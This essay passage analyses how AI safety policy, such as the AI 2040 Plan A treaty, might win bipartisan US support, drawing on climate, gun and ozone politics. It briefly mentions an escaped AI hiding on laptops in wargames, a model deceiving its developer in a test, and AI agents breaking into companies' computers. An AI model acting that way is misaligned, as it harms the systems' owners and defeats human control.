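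It is harder to tell whether the limit on research computing needs a government. Kokotajlo guesses that developers now use about half their computing power for research and training, and that capping that share at 20% would slow progress by a quarter to a half. Outside inspectors could check compliance fairly easily, since they would only need to know roughly what a data centre is doing. He also says some researchers at the companies are interested, so the leading firms could perhaps agree to try it if competition law allowed. But a company that secretly went back to 50% would have two and a half times as much computing power for research and training as an equally large rival that kept its word. With that incentive to cheat, an agreement among firms probably wouldn't last long.

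Whistleblower protection needs a law even though the problem doesn't involve competition with rivals. A good employer can promise not to punish staff who report dangers, but a voluntary promise isn't enough because the developers whose staff most need it are the least likely to make it.

The chip step has two parts, because each government has to know where its own chips are before it can prove anything to the other. Kokotajlo worries that the US and China might both want a deal and still fail to get one, because China couldn't say where its smuggled chips were and the US would suspect a secret project. Each government can start locating its own chips now through domestic law, whether or not a treaty follows.

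The order of the steps can also affect where each one belongs. The scenario begins with the deal, but Kokotajlo has since accepted part of a critique by Richard Ngo. He now wishes the team had shown the US regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. He thinks China would take the request more seriously and the benefits would come sooner. This order also makes the American politics easier, because a domestic limit needs an act of Congress, while a formal treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate and China's consent.

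Kokotajlo's case for going first depends on his belief that Chinese developers get most of their ideas from American developers, so slowing the Americans would also slow the Chinese. He called these thoughts tentative. If Chinese developers could make rapid progress on their own, American companies and their allies in Congress would not accept the limit for long, and the step would again need an agreement between countries.

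### The odds, and Friedman's objection

The authors don't claim that any of this is likely. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing the interview, report that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors gave it 3 to 15%. The first range may be higher because it includes agreements that only resemble Plan A. Friedman also reports their estimate that the agreement has a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Together these numbers imply about a 2 to 10% chance that the world gets such an agreement and it works for a decade. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A.

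Friedman credits this honesty, but he thinks the numbers show the main flaw. He argues that the scenario, presented as a stress test of a policy, simply assumes the political change that the policy depends on. "An election mandate is not an administrative apparatus," he writes. In the story, an alarmed president quickly directs the laboratories, reorganises the data centres and commits the country for a decade. In reality, private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the money, courts hear the property claims, and the Senate has to consent to treaties.

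He also doubts that the United States and China could agree on terms. Access to American research and time to catch up would make a deal attractive to China, but those are the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. Monitoring can detect cheating but doesn't give either country a reason to stay in an agreement that no longer suits it.

The AI Futures Project generally answers such criticism by calling *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one it considers plausible enough to aim for. Alexander says that America makes only good choices in the story by design, while other countries behave realistically and sometimes try to thwart it. He explains that one purpose is to give voters a minimum standard. Even if Plan A never happens, they can ask whether a politician's AI proposal leads anywhere as good.

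Kokotajlo adds that governments can change their minds very fast. In his account, the Trump administration went from treating a licensing regime as evil to ordering a halt to a Claude model's deployment because it feared that users could get around the model's safeguards.

This reply deals with the charge of bad forecasting, and a team may sensibly recommend something unlikely. But Friedman's main complaint is that the recommendation is addressed to a president who already wants a deal. He is right that this is of little use to a reader in 2026 who wonders how such a president would come to power, or what would persuade Congress.

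His objection is weaker against some steps than others, though. Building a monitoring device or passing a whistleblower law doesn't require an alarmed president, and Friedman calls verification research and stronger domestic regulators sensible investments. He would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and domestic laws that can outlast a change of leadership, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility.

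The remaining disagreement is largely about time. Kokotajlo thinks it about as likely as not that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If it does, Friedman's gradual approach would probably be too slow. But by the same estimate, the 2029 deal in *AI 2040* has only about an even chance of being made before the automation it is supposed to control.

### Where the support would come from

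Nobody can prove that political support will appear, but a plan should at least name the people whose consent it needs, explain what might persuade them, and identify the steps that are still worth taking without their support.

*AI 2040* does offer an explanation, in which AI disrupts jobs, voters get worried, and candidates respond. But a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if AI is the deciding issue in an election, the candidate with the simplest solution wins, and taking over the AI companies is a much simpler idea than a verified treaty with China. Kokotajlo himself expects large parts of the public to favour a complete shutdown. A frightened electorate could easily choose a president with a mandate for something other than Plan A, so a planner who relies on public alarm has to explain why it would lead to Plan A in particular.

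The story doesn't specify its wise president's party, but a commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that only a right-wing president could make such a deal, just as only Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China. The argument has some merit, because opponents find it hard to call a known hawk soft. But if Plan A could work only under a Republican, it would depend on Republicans winning the presidency in 2028, which would make it partisan regardless of intent.

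A simple check is to imagine the other party winning the next election and see which steps fail. This matters in practice for a plan as long as *AI 2040*, in which the deal starts in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Americans will hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and the White House changed parties after four of the five presidential elections from 2008 to 2024.

Kokotajlo's role-playing exercises illustrate the danger. His team has run about 100, and about ten began with both countries already interested in something like Plan A. Those went much better on average than the rest. But in one, the players limited computing power without making research public. They made little progress on alignment over several years, and then a new administration lifted the limits and lost control of its AI. He thinks something similar happened about twice.

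Such games can't show how real governments would behave, since the players are guessing, but they do cast some doubt on a claim by Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on *AI 2040*. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Greenblatt as considering the plan fairly robust to partial or poor execution. A government that adopts only the easiest parts may get a delay but little benefit from it, which would give the next government a strong reason to end it.

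### Acting while few people are watching

Legislators often find it easier to agree when the public isn't paying attention. In a 2021 essay, Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias called the part of American lawmaking that works this way the "Secret Congress". When an issue is in the news, helping to pass a bill can give the other party a victory, and a legislator's own supporters may punish that. When hardly anyone has heard of the issue, legislators can trade favours and compromise. For example, the huge spending package that President Trump signed in December 2020 banned many surprise medical bills and required a phase-down of a group of powerful greenhouse gases, and few voters noticed either measure.

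The political scientist Frances Lee found evidence for part of this in a study of Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. On subjects with no obvious left or right side, such as space exploration, senators split along party lines about a third of the time when the president stayed out of it and more than half the time when the president took a position. Presidents may choose to speak about questions that were already likely to divide the parties, so their involvement may not explain the whole difference.

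The broader argument has the same problem. Some bills stay out of the news because both parties already agree on them, so it would be wrong to credit secrecy for the agreement. And the Illinois audit law passed easily even though it was in the news.

Keeping an issue quiet also makes it harder to restrain rich companies. Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, compared fights over corporate takeover rules in several countries for his 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*. He found that business usually gets its way when voters aren't interested, because lobbyists know the subject and are always there when decisions are made. The ten-year ban on state AI laws nearly became law this way. The House passed it in May 2025 inside an enormous budget bill, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative, later said she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was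 in it. The Senate removed the ban only after people had noticed it.

So the quiet route suits technical steps that cost little and have no strong opponent, such as money for monitoring devices, a system for tracking chips and more experts at government agencies. Few voters have an opinion on the equipment that would let a data centre serve customers but not train new models, although AI in general is no longer an obscure subject. The limit on research computing doesn't suit this route, because some of the richest companies in the world would lose a large part of their research and would find out about the limit however quietly a committee worked.

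### Waiting for public demand, or creating it

Measures like that need public demand. A senator is more likely to risk voting against a powerful industry if voters at home care about the result. Events in 2026 suggest that public demand can move politicians in both parties. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans running in the midterm elections had been quicker than the Democrats' likely presidential candidates to embrace ideas such as a pause on data centres. The midterm candidates were responding to voters who had turned sharply against data centres.

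The same report shows a danger for anyone who wants to stay non-partisan: once party strategists see that an issue is popular, they want it to belong to their side. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, called it "a big strategic error" for the Democratic Party not to be the one "owning" the issue, and asked what would happen if JD Vance came out for a data-centre moratorium first. Competition between the parties can help for a while, since each tries to offer more than the other. But if one party comes to own the issue, the other has a reason to oppose whatever it proposes.

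The public may also demand the wrong thing. A pause on data centres would slow AI somewhat, but it would not bring audits or a capability ceiling. Kokotajlo says that for a decade or two nearly everyone he knew expected the public to worry mainly about jobs. The fight over data centres' water use surprised him, as did the number of Americans who take the possibility of an AI takeover seriously. In his team's exercises, the public usually gets very angry and achieves little.

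Waiting for demand therefore makes sense if a step is too burdensome to pass without it, and if voters of both parties want that step or something close to it. Trying to create demand raises the questions of who should do it and whether a mass movement can avoid taking sides. Waiting also takes time, and Kokotajlo's estimate suggests there may be little left.

### Having a proposal ready for an accident

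A planner may instead prepare a detailed proposal and keep it ready until an accident changes what is politically possible. Alexander defends *AI 2040* partly on these grounds, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then will shape what follows.

American drug regulation shows how this can work. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, and by the middle of 1962 his colleagues had weakened his bill considerably. Then Americans learned that a government reviewer had narrowly kept thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the US market. By October, Congress had unanimously passed a law that required companies to prove their drugs were effective before selling them. Thalidomide's problem was safety rather than effectiveness, but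 the proposal to require proof of effectiveness was already available. The law left out Kefauver's measures to lower drug prices, which had been a major aim of his campaign.

Preparing a policy before a disaster isn't always enough to get it passed. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. The following April, 54 senators voted to extend background checks on gun buyers, but the measure needed 60 votes. An accident helps a policy most when the parties haven't yet settled into opposite positions on it.

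Covid gives some support to both sides. Zvi uses it to show how quickly governments can do things that seemed impossible. Within weeks, they closed businesses, told people to stay at home and handed out trillions of dollars. He thinks better plans in January and February 2020 would have been extremely valuable, even though almost everyone would have dismissed them. In March, the Senate passed a $2 trillion relief bill by 96 votes to 0. But later that year, Americans split along party lines over masks and closures. A crisis can briefly unite the parties, so a plan that depends on a crisis needs its most important laws passed early in it.

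The Hugging Face attack was a first test for AI, with mixed results. Training pauses and the White House accord followed, but the main federal safety bill was still only a proposal at the end of the year. Either the accident wasn't frightening enough, or nobody had a bill that both parties were ready to pass.

A larger accident might come too late to help. In the team's exercises, American and Chinese leaders quite often agree to shut down their data centres after something terrible happens, such as an AI escaping, but Kokotajlo says it is usually too late by then. About four of the roughly 100 games ended with most of the world's data centres off and an escaped AI hiding on scattered collections of laptops. Anyone who relies on a crisis has to hope for one bad enough to frighten governments that people can still survive and control.

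Preparation has to include equipment as well as legal text. If the US and China agreed to a pause tomorrow, Kokotajlo says, inspectors could go to the data centres and touch the chips to check that they were cold. That would work, but the data centres would also stop serving their customers. With monitoring devices in stock, the two countries could let existing data centres keep serving customers and block only the training of new models. Alexander estimates that getting the technology ready would take one to two years. For a deal in January 2029, work would have to start between January 2027 and January 2028, probably before any crisis has created the will to use the technology.

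Planners also have to decide how drastic a proposal to prepare, because no one knows how much support an accident will create. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that a sudden surge of political will would be one of humanity's best chances, and that Plan A would waste it by letting researchers keep publishing their discoveries. One of the authors replied that the team had included Plan S, the complete shutdown, because it was a serious proposal and might even be better. A planner could reasonably prepare both a modest bill and a severe one.

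Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes in a passage quoted by Zvi that people who disagree about the danger agree now on a set of triggers, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%. If enough of them occurred within a certain time, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown or pause.

Both sides can accept this because they disagree about what will happen. Suppose a slowdown would cost the economy 100 units. A sceptic who thinks the triggers have a 2% chance of being met expects an average cost of 2 units, and in return the other side stops pressing for a slowdown in the meantime. Someone who puts the chance at 50% expects even odds of getting the slowdown, with much less opposition. They can agree to this without persuading each other about AI or joining the same party.

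Zvi likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it. He writes that people in AI have rushed past one supposed red line after another. Buterin's version depends on goodwill, but Congress could write the triggers into a law and name the body that decides whether they have occurred. Passing the law in advance would probably take 60 votes in the Senate, and opponents would then need 60 votes to repeal it when the triggers occurred.

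## How a safety issue becomes tied to one party

Most safety laws need 60 Senate votes, which are much harder to get once voters associate a cause with one party. Politicisation and polarisation can both create that association. An issue is politicised when it moves from specialists and officials into open contest between parties, and polarised when the gap widens between the parties' politicians or between their voters. An issue can be politicised without being polarised, as data centres were in 2026, when candidates from both parties campaigned against them.

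### Voters learn from politicians which side is theirs

Few people have the time or training to judge a technical danger themselves. According to *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), they rely on shortcuts, such as what their party and favourite news outlets say, often with little regard for accuracy. A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that shows supporters which side of an issue is theirs.

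The classic evidence that politicians move first comes from Carmines and Stimson's *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (1986), a study of how the Democrats became the more liberal party on racial desegregation. They scored desegregation votes in both houses of Congress from 1945 to 1980 and compared each party's average with national surveys. Republicans were initially more liberal on the issue. The Senate began to shift in 1959, after an election in which liberal Democrats replaced several liberal northern Republicans.

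Voters took years to notice that the parties were dividing on race. In 1960 a survey asked which party was more likely to see that black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing. About 23% named the Democrats, 21% named the Republicans, and 56% saw no difference. The racial views of the two parties' supporters started to separate only in 1963, about four years after the parties in the Senate began to divide.

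Carmines and Stimson call this process "issue evolution". Politicians from the two parties take different positions on an issue, and voters eventually notice the difference. Voters who care about the issue then come to like one party more and the other less, and finally the parties' supporters hold different views. The statistics fit that order. Earlier votes in Congress reduced the unexplained variation in how far supporters had moved apart by 34%, and voters' feelings about the parties reduced it by 57%. Once the model included those feelings, the votes in Congress explained nothing more, as one would expect if they affected supporters only through the later steps.

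The gap among voters kept growing in the 1970s, when race was no longer prominent in politics. A divided electorate may stay divided after the original dispute has died down, so the few years between a split in Congress and a split among voters are valuable to a planner. But the study covers a single issue and rests on 15 surveys, and the model assumes that nothing changed in the years between elections. Carmines and Stimson also doubted that anyone could predict which issues would develop this way, because politicians send out many signals and voters ignore most of them.

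The political scientist Kyle Saunders has argued for decades that this account is incomplete. In *AIPolitics 18* (2026), he says that voters also sort themselves. Once the parties make their positions clear, people with consistent views move to the party that already suits them. If party leaders decide what voters think, a planner should mainly worry about what those leaders say about AI. But if voters sort themselves, AI will eventually divide them along their existing views on regulation, technology and jobs, and choosing sponsors carefully can only delay that. The four-year lag fits both explanations, because voters can't sort themselves until they see a clear difference between the parties.

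So far, the parties' leaders have not taken clearly different positions on AI. Saunders finds that in 2026 the issue divides politicians and donors within each party. Among Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley and the strategist Steve Bannon oppose the industry, while the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks promote it. Among Democrats, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders are critical of the industry, while Representative Ritchie Torres and the investor Reid Hoffman are supportive.

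He groups people by whether they favor AI, not by whether they support safety rules. He counts Gavin Newsom, who signed California's safety law, and Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's, among the pro-AI Democrats. That is good news for a planner, because a politician can like AI and still support regulating it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that such mixed views are worth preserving, because when opinions collapse into two camps, fewer people are left who can surprise their own side by agreeing with the other.

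### How Americans split over climate change

Climate change is the case that AI safety advocates most fear repeating. Before the negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, Republican and Democratic voters held much the same beliefs about the climate. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, Gallup found that the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried a great deal about climate change grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 points in 2017. The gap grew even though better evidence made scientists more certain over the same period.

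The usual explanation is that the fossil fuel industry misled the public. Oil, coal and car companies backed the Global Climate Coalition, which fought emission limits from 1989 until 2002. The sociologist Justin Farrell analysed more than 40,000 texts that 164 organisations opposed to climate action produced between 1993 and 2013. Organisations with corporate funding were more likely to have written polarising material. This is good evidence about who wrote the arguments, but it doesn't show how many voters heard or believed them.

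Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested a different explanation, that Democratic politicians' messages had made Republican voters more sceptical about climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 into a measure of climate scepticism and used software to count the party cues in news coverage. Scepticism among Republicans rose with the number of Democratic messages about the climate, and the messages tended to come first. In an experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science expressed more doubt about it.

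In their essay for the Breakthrough Institute, the two researchers describe the climate news that Republicans would have seen. At times, more than half of the stories mentioned leading Democrats, and at least 90% of the Democrats' messages supported climate science or climate action. Leading Republicans recently appeared in fewer than 10% of stories. While George W. Bush was president, fewer than a fifth of Republican messages cast doubt on the science, and in 2008 the party's presidential candidate, John McCain, campaigned for a cap on emissions. Republican leaders became more hostile under Barack Obama.

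The clearest example is Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, whose documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. Three quarters of Republicans disliked him at the time. The following year, he featured in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate change and more than half of Fox News's. He probably did more than anyone to get Americans to notice climate change, but in doing so he also signaled to Republicans that it was a Democratic issue.

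Merkley and Stecula make a good case that Democratic cues mattered, but a weaker case that industry didn't. They found that people who denied climate change appeared in at most a quarter of news articles between 1984 and 2014, and that industry groups in the news expressed denial only 16% of the time. Yet they concede that the denial campaign may have influenced Republican politicians, whose support matters more than that of newspaper readers to a company trying to stop a bill. The polling evidence is also weaker because a major climate bill could have put Democrats in the news and alarmed Republicans at the same time, though the experiment provides some protection against this problem.

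A study by the econometrician Jan Magnus finds that social pressure shapes American opinion on the climate much more than the media do. That doesn't rule out party cues, since people can pick them up from neighbours as well as from television. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. The amount of news conservatives followed was perhaps the best predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their views about evolution. Cues seem to matter most when people don't already have a firm belief.

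AI today resembles climate change in the 1990s in several ways. The danger is complicated and partly in the future, experts raised it first, and the strongest remedies involve regulation and treaties that would cost a rich industry a lot of money. Most voters have also had little time to form firm beliefs about it, so one famous politician could tie AI safety to a single party, as Gore did with climate change. Bernie Sanders is an obvious possibility, given his campaign to pause the building of data centres.

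The comparison with fossil fuels fails in two places. First, some leading AI developers have, roughly speaking, published warnings that their own product might kill everybody and asked to be regulated, which oil companies did not do. Second, an AI system can break into other companies' computers within days, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, whereas a coal plant operating normally adds a little to a problem that builds up over decades. A dramatic accident gives both parties something to react to before either has a settled position.

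### Disliking the remedy

Democrats in the news usually described a danger and called for a policy to address it, so Republicans may have been reacting to the policy. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) directly studied solution aversion, the tendency to doubt that a problem exists when one dislikes the proposed solution.

Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, followed by a proposed policy. Some read about a carbon tax or another form of regulation, and others about a free-market approach such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation believed temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market approach. The proposed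 policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

Liberals did the same thing on another subject, which suggests the habit isn't limited to one party. When the researchers presented looser gun laws as an answer to violent home break-ins, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

The difference between 22% and 55% looks enormous, but the experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. Suppose that 30 Republicans read each version. The usual margin of error on the difference would then be

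1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78/30 + 0.55 × 0.45/30) ≈ 0.23,

so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 56 points. The effect is probably real, but a planner shouldn't count on its being that large.

Someone who opposes new federal agencies, and first hears about the risk of a runaway AI model in an argument for creating one, has a motive to doubt the risk. Someone on the left might react the same way to an argument for giving the armed forces control of the best systems. In the experiment, the Republicans who accepted the warming forecast had read about green technology, and accepting the forecast did not commit them to a carbon tax. But a planner who believes that only binding limits will work can't avoid this reaction by recommending something milder.

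### When specialists lose control

Before an issue can become tied to one party, it has to reach politicians and the public. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied how this happens. They noticed that American policy on a subject often barely changes for decades and then changes drastically in a few years, a pattern they called "punctuated equilibrium". *Essays on Policy Dynamics* explains that the same institutions produce both the quiet periods and the sudden changes, partly because people and governments can pay attention to only a few things at once.

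During the quiet periods, a small group of specialists controls the subject, and most outsiders accept its description of what is at stake. Baumgartner and Jones call this a "policy monopoly", and their proposal for *Agendas and Instability* uses nuclear power as its main example. In Congress, one joint committee had exclusive authority over civilian and military nuclear bills from 1946 to 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*.

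The monopoly depended on people thinking of nuclear power as cheap, modern electricity. Once critics had persuaded enough people to think about accidents and waste, other committees, courts and state regulators had a reason to get involved. Each new hearing gave the critics another audience, which brought in more officials. Starting in the late 1970s, utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years. The industry was already in decline when the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made matters worse.

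The theory explains sudden attention better than it explains partisanship. Specialists lost control of nuclear power policy, but the issue did not immediately divide Democrats and Republicans. Which party takes which side depends more on the cues, the remedy and the companies involved than on attention. The theory also gives planners a reason to welcome attention, since big policy changes rarely happen without it.

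AI never had a single powerful committee, but until about 2023 a small group of researchers, companies and officials did most of the talking about its dangers.

### How the National Rifle Association changed the gun debate

A single organisation can also make an issue more partisan by changing what it stands for. For much of the 20th century, the National Rifle Association (NRA) was largely a club for hunters and target shooters, and it accepted some federal gun laws. By the mid-1970s its leaders planned to move the headquarters from Washington to Colorado and concentrate on sport and conservation. At the annual convention in Cincinnati in May 1977, members who wanted to fight gun control rewrote the rules overnight, removed the leaders and put Harlon Carter, a hard-line opponent of gun laws, in charge. In 1980 the NRA endorsed the Republican Ronald Reagan, the first time it had backed a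 presidential candidate.

The Republican platform already opposed federal registration of guns in 1976, so the convention didn't start the change alone. Congress also took years to divide along party lines. When the House voted in 1994 to ban many semi-automatic weapons, 77 Democrats voted against the ban and 38 Republicans voted for it. When the House voted on a similar ban in 2022, only five Democrats opposed it and two Republicans supported it.

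| House vote on banning assault weapons | Democrats against | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 30% | 22% |
| 2022 | 2% | 1% |

The parties took decades to divide completely over gun laws. During that time, the NRA gave gun owners reasons to see such laws as an attack on people like them, and before each election it could tell them which candidates had voted for one.

Like guns, AI has an organised industry that spends heavily on elections. It also has activists on both sides who see the issue as a matter of freedom or survival and might take over a moderate organisation, as Carter's supporters did. But AI developers have customers instead of members. Gun owners had a constitutional right to defend and a way of life that many had inherited from their parents, and few people feel that way about a chatbot. This could change if a safety law took away something that millions of people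 used every day, which a rule about how a company tests its next model would not do.

### Why ozone stayed out of party politics

The most encouraging comparison is the effort to protect the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned them in most sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later strengthened this to a near-total ban. President Reagan, a conservative Republican who generally disliked regulation, supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0.

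People disagreed at first. Producers spent years disputing the science and formed a lobby against limits. Some members of Reagan's cabinet opposed the treaty, and newspapers reported that his interior secretary had recommended hats and sunglasses instead.

Several things helped. The ozone hole was measurable and frightening, and people of both parties worried about skin cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans would be more than a hundred times the costs. Above all, DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986. CFCs made up only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to be able to sell substitutes if regulation made them profitable. Some Republicans in the House tried to undo the phase-out in 1995, but they failed, and much of the industry had already switched to other chemicals.

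AI has a comparable advantage because a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, and some of them want rules. Experts also warned of the danger before most people could see it. But DuPont could switch refrigerants, whereas nobody has a harmless substitute for a more capable AI system. Advanced AI is also the main product of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so limiting it would cost them far more than 2% of their revenue and could shift power between countries.

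The comparison with ozone is also weak because the evidence of AI risk is easier to dispute. Anyone could look at a map of the ozone hole, but a test that shows a model deceiving its developer leaves room for argument about what the model would do outside the test. The Hugging Face attack was closer to the ozone map as evidence because it harmed a real company. The ozone case therefore gives a planner more reason to hope for agreement on narrow, inexpensive measures such as incident reporting than on a capability ceiling.

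### Biden's order and its revocation

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its main provision on severe risks used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about supplies for national defence, to make developers tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and share the results of safety tests. No developer was known to have used that many at the time. The order also covered discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and the immigration of skilled workers, so someone who objected to one part could easily dismiss the whole order.

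In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later he signed his own order, which called for AI free from "engineered social agendas".

Some people in AI safety blame advocates for tying the issue to one party. They say advocates took technical proposals to whoever was in power, which happened to be the Biden administration, and that putting even a few of those proposals into effect turned Republicans against a cause that had been fairly neutral. An executive order is a poor start for a bipartisan policy because it needs no vote from the other party.

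Critics of the order add that the advocates got little in return. A company could report that its model seemed dangerous and still release it. Reducing the risk much further would have required laws, and bypassing Congress made those laws harder to pass. A defender can reply that Congress was unlikely to act soon. The order also got officials and companies used to the idea of safety testing, and a company that has to report bad results has some reason to avoid them.

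The opposing view is that Republicans were rejecting Biden and regulation in general, and would have done so whatever the advocates did. Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day, so the AI order's inclusion is weak evidence of an objection specific to AI. An advocate who spoke to Republican congressional staff in 2025 found that they weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks but were waiting to learn the administration's position, as one would expect if they took their cue from the president.

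The record since Biden left office is mixed, but it mostly suggests that his order did not turn Republicans against safety itself. If it had, they should have kept opposing safety measures under other names. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", but kept its work on testing models for security risks. That year the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and nearly every Republican senator voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. In September 2026 Trump signed an accord on outside auditors.

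Still, the advocates could have done better, because Republican partners were available. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed a licensing system seven weeks before Biden's order. In April 2024 two other Republican senators, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, helped to propose federal oversight of models that could aid biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Neither proposal became law, and more support from advocates might not have changed that. But a reporting law sponsored by Hawley or Romney would have been harder to describe as left-wing, and a president couldn't have revoked it on his first day.

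So the order probably did lasting damage to the word "safety" but only temporary damage to the policies. The advocates are partly responsible, though the biggest cause was that new presidents ordinarily undo what their predecessors did, which should have been foreseeable in 2023.

### Does every prominent issue become partisan?

A fatalist would say that any issue that matters enough to voters and politicians will divide the American parties, whatever its advocates do. If so, a planner who wants major laws must eventually choose a party, and time spent courting both is wasted.

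Merkley and Stecula warn that making an issue more prominent can also politicise it, because prominent issues attract politicians, and politicians of different parties usually want to disagree. Changes in news coverage have made this more likely. They report that politicians appeared in about a third of news stories in the late 1970s and about two thirds in 2016.

Vaccines are a worrying example. The same essay, written early in the Covid pandemic, cited them as an issue that had kept broad support in both parties. In 2019, according to Gallup, 67% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans (including people who leaned towards each party) said it was extremely important for parents to have their children vaccinated. By 2024 the figures were 63% and 26%. The gap grew from 15 points to 37 in those five years, even though doctors were not campaigning for the Democrats.

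The fatalist's claim that prominent issues become partisan is hard to test, because a fatalist can say that any prominent issue on which the parties agree isn't prominent enough yet. This is a better objection than Carmines and Stimson's observation that most issues lie dormant, since the claim concerns only the few that don't. It is too early to count AI as a counterexample. AI had become a major concern for over half of voters by November 2026, and the parties in Congress had not taken clear opposing sides. But if Carmines and Stimson's four-year lag applied to AI, a split that began in Congress in 2027 might not show up among voters until about 2031.

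A bill needs only a certain number of votes, so the fatalist is also wrong to treat partisanship as all or nothing. Congress has passed measures on some of the most divisive subjects in American politics. In June 2022, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, 15 Republican senators voted for a law that tightened checks on gun buyers under 21. That September, 21 Republican senators helped approve the Kigali Amendment, an addition to the Montreal Protocol that limits a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. American manufacturers wanted it because they expected to sell the replacements.

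Either of those coalitions would supply far more than the four Republican votes Democrats will need to end debate in the new Senate. But both measures were narrow, and the Kigali Amendment had business support. These examples are less relevant the more a plan demands of the richest companies.

Advocates can't control whether AI safety becomes partisan. A president can make it so with one speech, and a party looking for an issue may adopt the cause without asking them. But advocates can influence how early the split comes and how much of the safety agenda becomes partisan, because they choose their sponsors and which remedies to put first. They had that choice in 2023 and 2024, when first Hawley and then Romney put their names to proposals. A few years of bipartisan support can be enough to pass an audit law, though a plan like *AI 2040* would need it for well over a decade.

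## Writing concrete proposals that favour no party

A few years of bipartisan support won't produce a law unless somebody writes a bill that members of both parties can vote for. Before writing one, a planner has to decide whether to recommend one policy or offer several and let politicians choose.

### Advocates and honest brokers

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. built his 2007 book *The Honest Broker* around that decision. His later summary, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes four roles for experts. A "pure scientist" does research and keeps out of policy. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions from decision-makers, as expert advisory committees do. An "issue advocate" tries to narrow the choice, often to one option. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" clarifies or widens the range of options, much as a travel website shows people where they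 could go without telling them where to go.

Suppose a senator asks about models that might help someone make a biological weapon. An arbiter reports what the models could do in tests. An advocate hands over a bill that requires outside audits. An honest broker explains how much harm audits, lawsuits, licences and inaction would each prevent, and what burdens each would impose.

Pielke considers open advocacy healthy for a democracy. He objects to "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as a scientific finding. An AI policy group would do this if it picked a technical threshold to cover the companies it wanted to regulate, then said that science required that number.

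Honest brokers give up influence by setting out several options instead of arguing for one. A legislator given five options can pick the cheapest and announce that the problem is solved. Setting out options fairly also takes more than one person, since everyone has biases, and Pielke thinks committees do it best. An advocate gives a busy legislator a specific text to vote on, but has to defend it when people find faults in it.

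Advocacy damages scientists' credibility less than many of them fear. For *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues showed 2,453 Americans a newspaper article by a fictional scientist. Some versions only gave information, while others also called for a law. A call for compulsory flu shots lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, but a call for a controversial law on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points, and one for a law on climate change made almost no difference. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes an earlier experiment in which a climate scientist lost a little credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Credibility seems to have depended more on which policy the scientist recommended than on whether he recommended one.

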